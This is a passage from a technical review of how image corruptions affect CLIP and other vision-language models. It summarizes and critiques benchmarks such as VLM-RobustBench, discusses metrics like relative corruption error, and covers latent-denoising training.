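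where μ is the part of the embedding that separates the classes, d_irr is the size of irrelevant features such as the background, δ is a change that the corruption makes to every picture alike, d_noise is the size of its random effects, and s is the severity. Take 1 for ‖μ‖², 3 for d_irr, 3 for ‖δ‖² and 1 for d_noise. The variance is then 0.25 on clean pictures, 0.125 at s = 1 and 0.05 at s = 2.

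This explains why the classes move closer together, but not quite why CLIP makes mistakes. In the simplified model, the class signal shrinks relative to the rest but never changes sign, so text embeddings that responded only to that signal would give the right answer at every severity. Mistakes occur only if the text embeddings also respond to the background or the noise, as real ones probably do.

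Mint, an intervention that spreads the predicted classes apart, gives better evidence than the correlation. It increased the variance between the true classes, and accuracy rose. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, ViT-L/14 improved from 39.6% to 47.0%, or to 45.8% when images arrived one at a time. Mint also moves each class's text embedding towards the images assigned to that class, so the extra variance may not account for the whole gain.

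### Which CLIP models lose least?

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 versions of CLIP on many tests. Their corruption test covers only the models trained on LAION and uses six depth-aware corruptions from ImageNet-3DCC: fog, flash, two focus errors and two kinds of motion blur. They plotted each model's accuracy on corrupted images against its accuracy on clean ones, and fitted separate lines for convolutional and transformer encoders. The convolutional line was steeper, and the difference in slope grew as the corruptions became more severe. They concluded that convolutional versions of CLIP are more robust.

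A steeper line shows that corrupted accuracy rises faster with clean accuracy, not that it is higher at every level of clean accuracy. One closely matched pair in their tables is ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-B/16, both trained on LAION-2B. Each averages 64% on seven sets of uncorrupted images, and at severity 5 of the depth-aware corruptions they score 35% and 34% respectively.

The choice of training data made a bigger difference. Training on a filtered collection of two billion pictures instead of LAION-2B raised accuracy under corruption from 34% to 40% for ViT-B/16 and from 42% to 50% for ViT-L/14. Both also gained six points on uncorrupted pictures, so most of the gain under corruption may be a general improvement. A filter that kept only attractive pictures raised ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on uncorrupted pictures by one point and lowered it on corrupted ones by two. This would make sense if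 web pretraining helps partly by exposing models to ugly pictures, but differences this small could easily be chance.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports results that seem to favor vision transformers over ResNets. Among CLIP models that OpenAI trained on the same data, the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions had 1.25 and 1.27 times the corruption error of ViT-L/14 on driving scenes. But ViT-L/14 is a much larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

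### Where answering models lose information

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, examined the internal stages of models that answer in text. Earlier studies had found that such models withstand many common corruptions, presumably because web training data contain them, so they chose seven that cause more trouble (four noises, two blurs and snow) and applied them to Pascal VOC pictures. Each model had to pick the main object from a list. To find where information was lost, they also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of the vision encoder and the projector. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures.

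| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on projector | Answer in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 38.0% → 38.2% |

In the two LLaVA models, nearly all of the loss that the projector passes on comes from the vision encoder. The text answers lose less than the encoder, but Chandhok and colleagues argue that the language model only appears to be the most robust part. BLIP-2's answers were mostly wrong even on clean pictures, although its encoder had the information to get 98% right. The model made little use of that information in its answers, so losing some of it to corruption had little effect on accuracy. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean either that a model copes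 well with a bad picture or that it was hardly using the picture.

### What the picture is worth

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, built a score that deals with this problem. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths (mild, medium and strong) and seven, such as flipping the picture, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which covers general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which contains professional-level problems in subjects from science to art.

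They also asked every question without its picture. Visual gain is a model's accuracy with the clean picture minus its accuracy with no picture at all. If an alteration lowers accuracy by Δ points, the relative corruption error is

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\Delta}{\text{visual gain}}\times 100\%.$$

Qwen3-VL-4B answers 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 40.2% without any, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The alteration that hurts it most lowers its accuracy by 26.3 points, which is 55% of the visual gain. This percentage is its relative corruption error for that alteration. If it were above 100%, the model would do better with no picture than with the altered one.

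The next table gives these scores for six of the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The mean RCE is the average over all 133 settings.

| Model | MMBench, clean | Visual gain | Worst loss | Mean RCE | MMMU-Pro, visual gain | Mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 48.2 | 26.3 | 3.9% | 7.1 | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 47.7 | 29.4 | 3.5% | 17.0 | 12.1% |
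| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 44.9 | 30.5 | 7.7% | 12.3 | 11.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 44.5 | 29.4 | 6.0% | 15.1 | 5.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 48.4 | 33.9 | 4.4% | 7.4 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 44.1 | 32.1 | 6.4% | 10.8 | 24.2% |

On MMBench, the nine vision-language models lose only about 2.5 points on average across the 133 settings, while a ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on ImageNet-C. The vision-language models probably cope better, but by less than these figures suggest. Many of the settings are mild or nearly harmless, such as adding a thin border. Choosing from a few listed answers is also easier than choosing from 1,000 classes, and the models average about 41% on MMBench without seeing the pictures.

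Saxena and colleagues also computed an mCE, with Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9. But its error on clean images is 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the score almost entirely reflects its better clean accuracy. The relative corruption error is more informative because it compares each model's error on corrupted images with its own error on clean ones.

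### Enlarged pictures and frosted glass

The losses vary greatly from one alteration to another. The table gives the average loss in points on MMBench for two families of models.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, mild | Medium | Strong | InternVL3.5, mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
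| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that resampling (recomputing the pixels when an image changes size) and geometric distortion disturb the small patches that a vision transformer processes, while noise and compression leave the layout intact.

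Their largest losses, up to 34 points, come from enlarging the picture sixfold. This is strange, because an enlarged picture still contains everything in the original. Saxena and colleagues do not specify whether they cropped the enlarged picture to its original size. If they did, only 1/36 of the scene would remain, and the answer would often lie outside it. The results for shrinking support this suspicion. Reducing a picture to 15% of its width and height keeps about 2% of its pixels, yet the Qwen models lose only 4.9 points and the InternVL models 9.7. If resampling itself were the problem, shrinking should also cause large losses.

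Mild frosted glass blur lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on average across nine models, while strong darkening lowers it by only 1.6. The paper also lists a 4.0-point loss under strong darkening for the three Qwen models alone. That figure looks like a mistake, because darkening turned right answers into wrong ones on only about 3% of questions for those models, and the loss cannot exceed that share. Mild glass blur is worse than strong darkening with either figure.

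Saxena and colleagues present this as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty, but the result may partly reflect how they labelled severity. Frosted glass blur randomly swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture, and the only setting they list is the strength of the smoothing. If the amount of swapping stays the same, the scrambled pixels are most exposed in the mild version, and stronger smoothing hides them. That would explain why the loss shrinks from mild to strong.

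### Which losses are real?

With 869 questions, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Each model's loss of accuracy is measured more precisely, because the model answers the same questions about the clean and altered pictures. At mild strength, alterations turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for one model's loss. The large losses are not due to chance, but a one-point difference between two models or alterations may well be.

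This matters for another of their findings, that a weaker setting reduced accuracy more than a stronger one for 30% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They counted differences of any size. But if an alteration had no effect, its three strengths would be out of order by chance five times in six, so many of the reversals probably involve harmless alterations and random differences of a fraction of a point.

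Some alterations can also change the right answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1, and mirroring them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues keep the original answers, so a model that sees a mirrored picture correctly will be marked wrong if the question asks which of two people stands on the left. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for a question about the colour of a car. These are not corruptions in the usual sense, and part of the loss comes from the unchanged answer key. Image style is the MMBench category with the largest average loss, 5.3 points, and an edit that reverses bright tones may change a picture's style.

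For the same reason, their advice to train models on flipped pictures needs care. A model that learned to treat a picture and its mirror image alike would get worse at telling left from right.

### Questions that need no picture

MMMU-Pro shows why visual gain matters. The nine models gain only 11.9 points on average from seeing its pictures, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 31.5% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and 24.4% without them. Its mean relative corruption error is −6.8%, meaning it did slightly better with altered pictures than with clean ones. Because the model hardly uses the pictures, the effect of altering them is mostly random, and the negative error is not evidence that noise helps.

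Dividing by such a small gain also makes the score unstable. Strong elastic distortion lowers Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points. Divided by the visual gain of 7.1 points, that is a relative corruption error of 104%, and Saxena and colleagues call such cases "truly adversarial". If the gain were 8.1 points, the figure would be 91%. With 532 questions, the measured gain is quite likely to be off by a point.

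Saxena and colleagues tested two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length before answering, but this did not protect them from degraded images. With clean images, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 50.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary model. But the average alteration lowered its score by 3.8 points, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary model, and the worst lowered it by 23.1 points, compared with 9.0. Better reasoning probably lets a model use more of the information in an image, so its accuracy falls further when the image is degraded. On MMBench, where both models already depended on the images, the average losses were similar (3.0 and about 2.5 points).

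### Captions, compressed models and JPEG

Other tests differ from *VLM-RobustBench* on which corruptions matter. In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) had eight older open models caption corrupted photographs and measured how similar the captions were in meaning to ones written by people. Motion blur and JPEG compression did the most damage, although JPEG compression hardly mattered in *VLM-RobustBench*. At the strongest JPEG setting, the lowest similarity score was 0.23, while the same models scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on clean photographs from one of the study's two datasets.

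The strength of the compression could explain much of the difference. The strongest JPEG setting in *VLM-RobustBench* is quality 20 out of 100. Dodge and Karam found in 2016 that the networks of that time lost accuracy only below about quality 10, so resistance to compression at quality 20 is not new. The tasks also differ. A caption can lose similarity by leaving out a detail that no multiple-choice question covers, or just by being worded differently.

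*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2 with a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models answered all 100 test questions correctly with sharp images, and each answered 97 correctly after a blur comparable to severity 2 in ImageNet-C. The 95% confidence interval for each model's drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 7 percentage points, so a test of this size could easily miss a real difference between them.

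Erol's experiment gives no real evidence that 4-bit storage makes Qwen more sensitive to blur, although Erol also suggests this because the uncompressed version lost nothing. Both versions got 97 right on the blurred pictures. The uncompressed version had also got 97 right before the blur, and the compressed one started at 100 only because Erol had chosen questions that it got right.

The compressed Qwen model is also overconfident, a problem that would matter more in use. On 2,000 ordinary questions about sharp pictures, its confidence averaged about 0.999, but it answered only 55.6% correctly. Software could not use that confidence to decide when a picture is too poor to trust the answer.

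It is also unclear whether more accurate models are more robust. Erol reports only a weak relationship on another benchmark, MMRobustBench, which applies 14 corruptions to seven sets of questions. Among the nine models that Saxena and colleagues compared on MMBench, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and a low relative corruption error is about 0.55. Nine models are too few to settle the question, and all of them are fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to larger closed ones.

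### Training a model to repair its own input

Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, propose a change to the training of models that answer in text. Ordinary training rewards only the right words, so the picture's representation inside the language model improves only indirectly. Their method adds a second task:

1. The vision encoder and projector turn the training picture into a series of embeddings.
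2. The method blends random noise into some of the embeddings, mostly those of the most noticeable patches. An embedding z becomes (1 − τ)z + τε, where ε is random noise and τ is a random strength.
3. It replaces others, mostly from less noticeable patches, with a fixed placeholder, which removes their content entirely.
4. The language model processes the damaged series along with the text. A small extra network then tries to recover the clean features of the damaged patches from one of the language model's middle layers.

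The training objective rewards this recovery as well as the right answer. It also includes terms that preserve how similar the patches of an image are to each other, so the model cannot succeed by making all the patches alike. The added damage and the extra network are used only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method on three open models, applying noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions to the pictures in existing benchmarks. They report higher accuracy and smaller losses than with ordinary training, at both moderate and severe strengths. One clear advantage over training on corrupted pictures is that the method damages only the embeddings, so the gains do not come from training on the test corruptions.

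The method probably has a limit as well. The standard recipe it builds on usually keeps the vision encoder fixed, and the method takes its clean targets from that same encoder. It can train the language model to use damaged features better, but it cannot recover detail that the encoder failed to extract from a blurred picture. In tests by Chandhok and colleagues, a probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder lost 7.6 points before the language model was involved.
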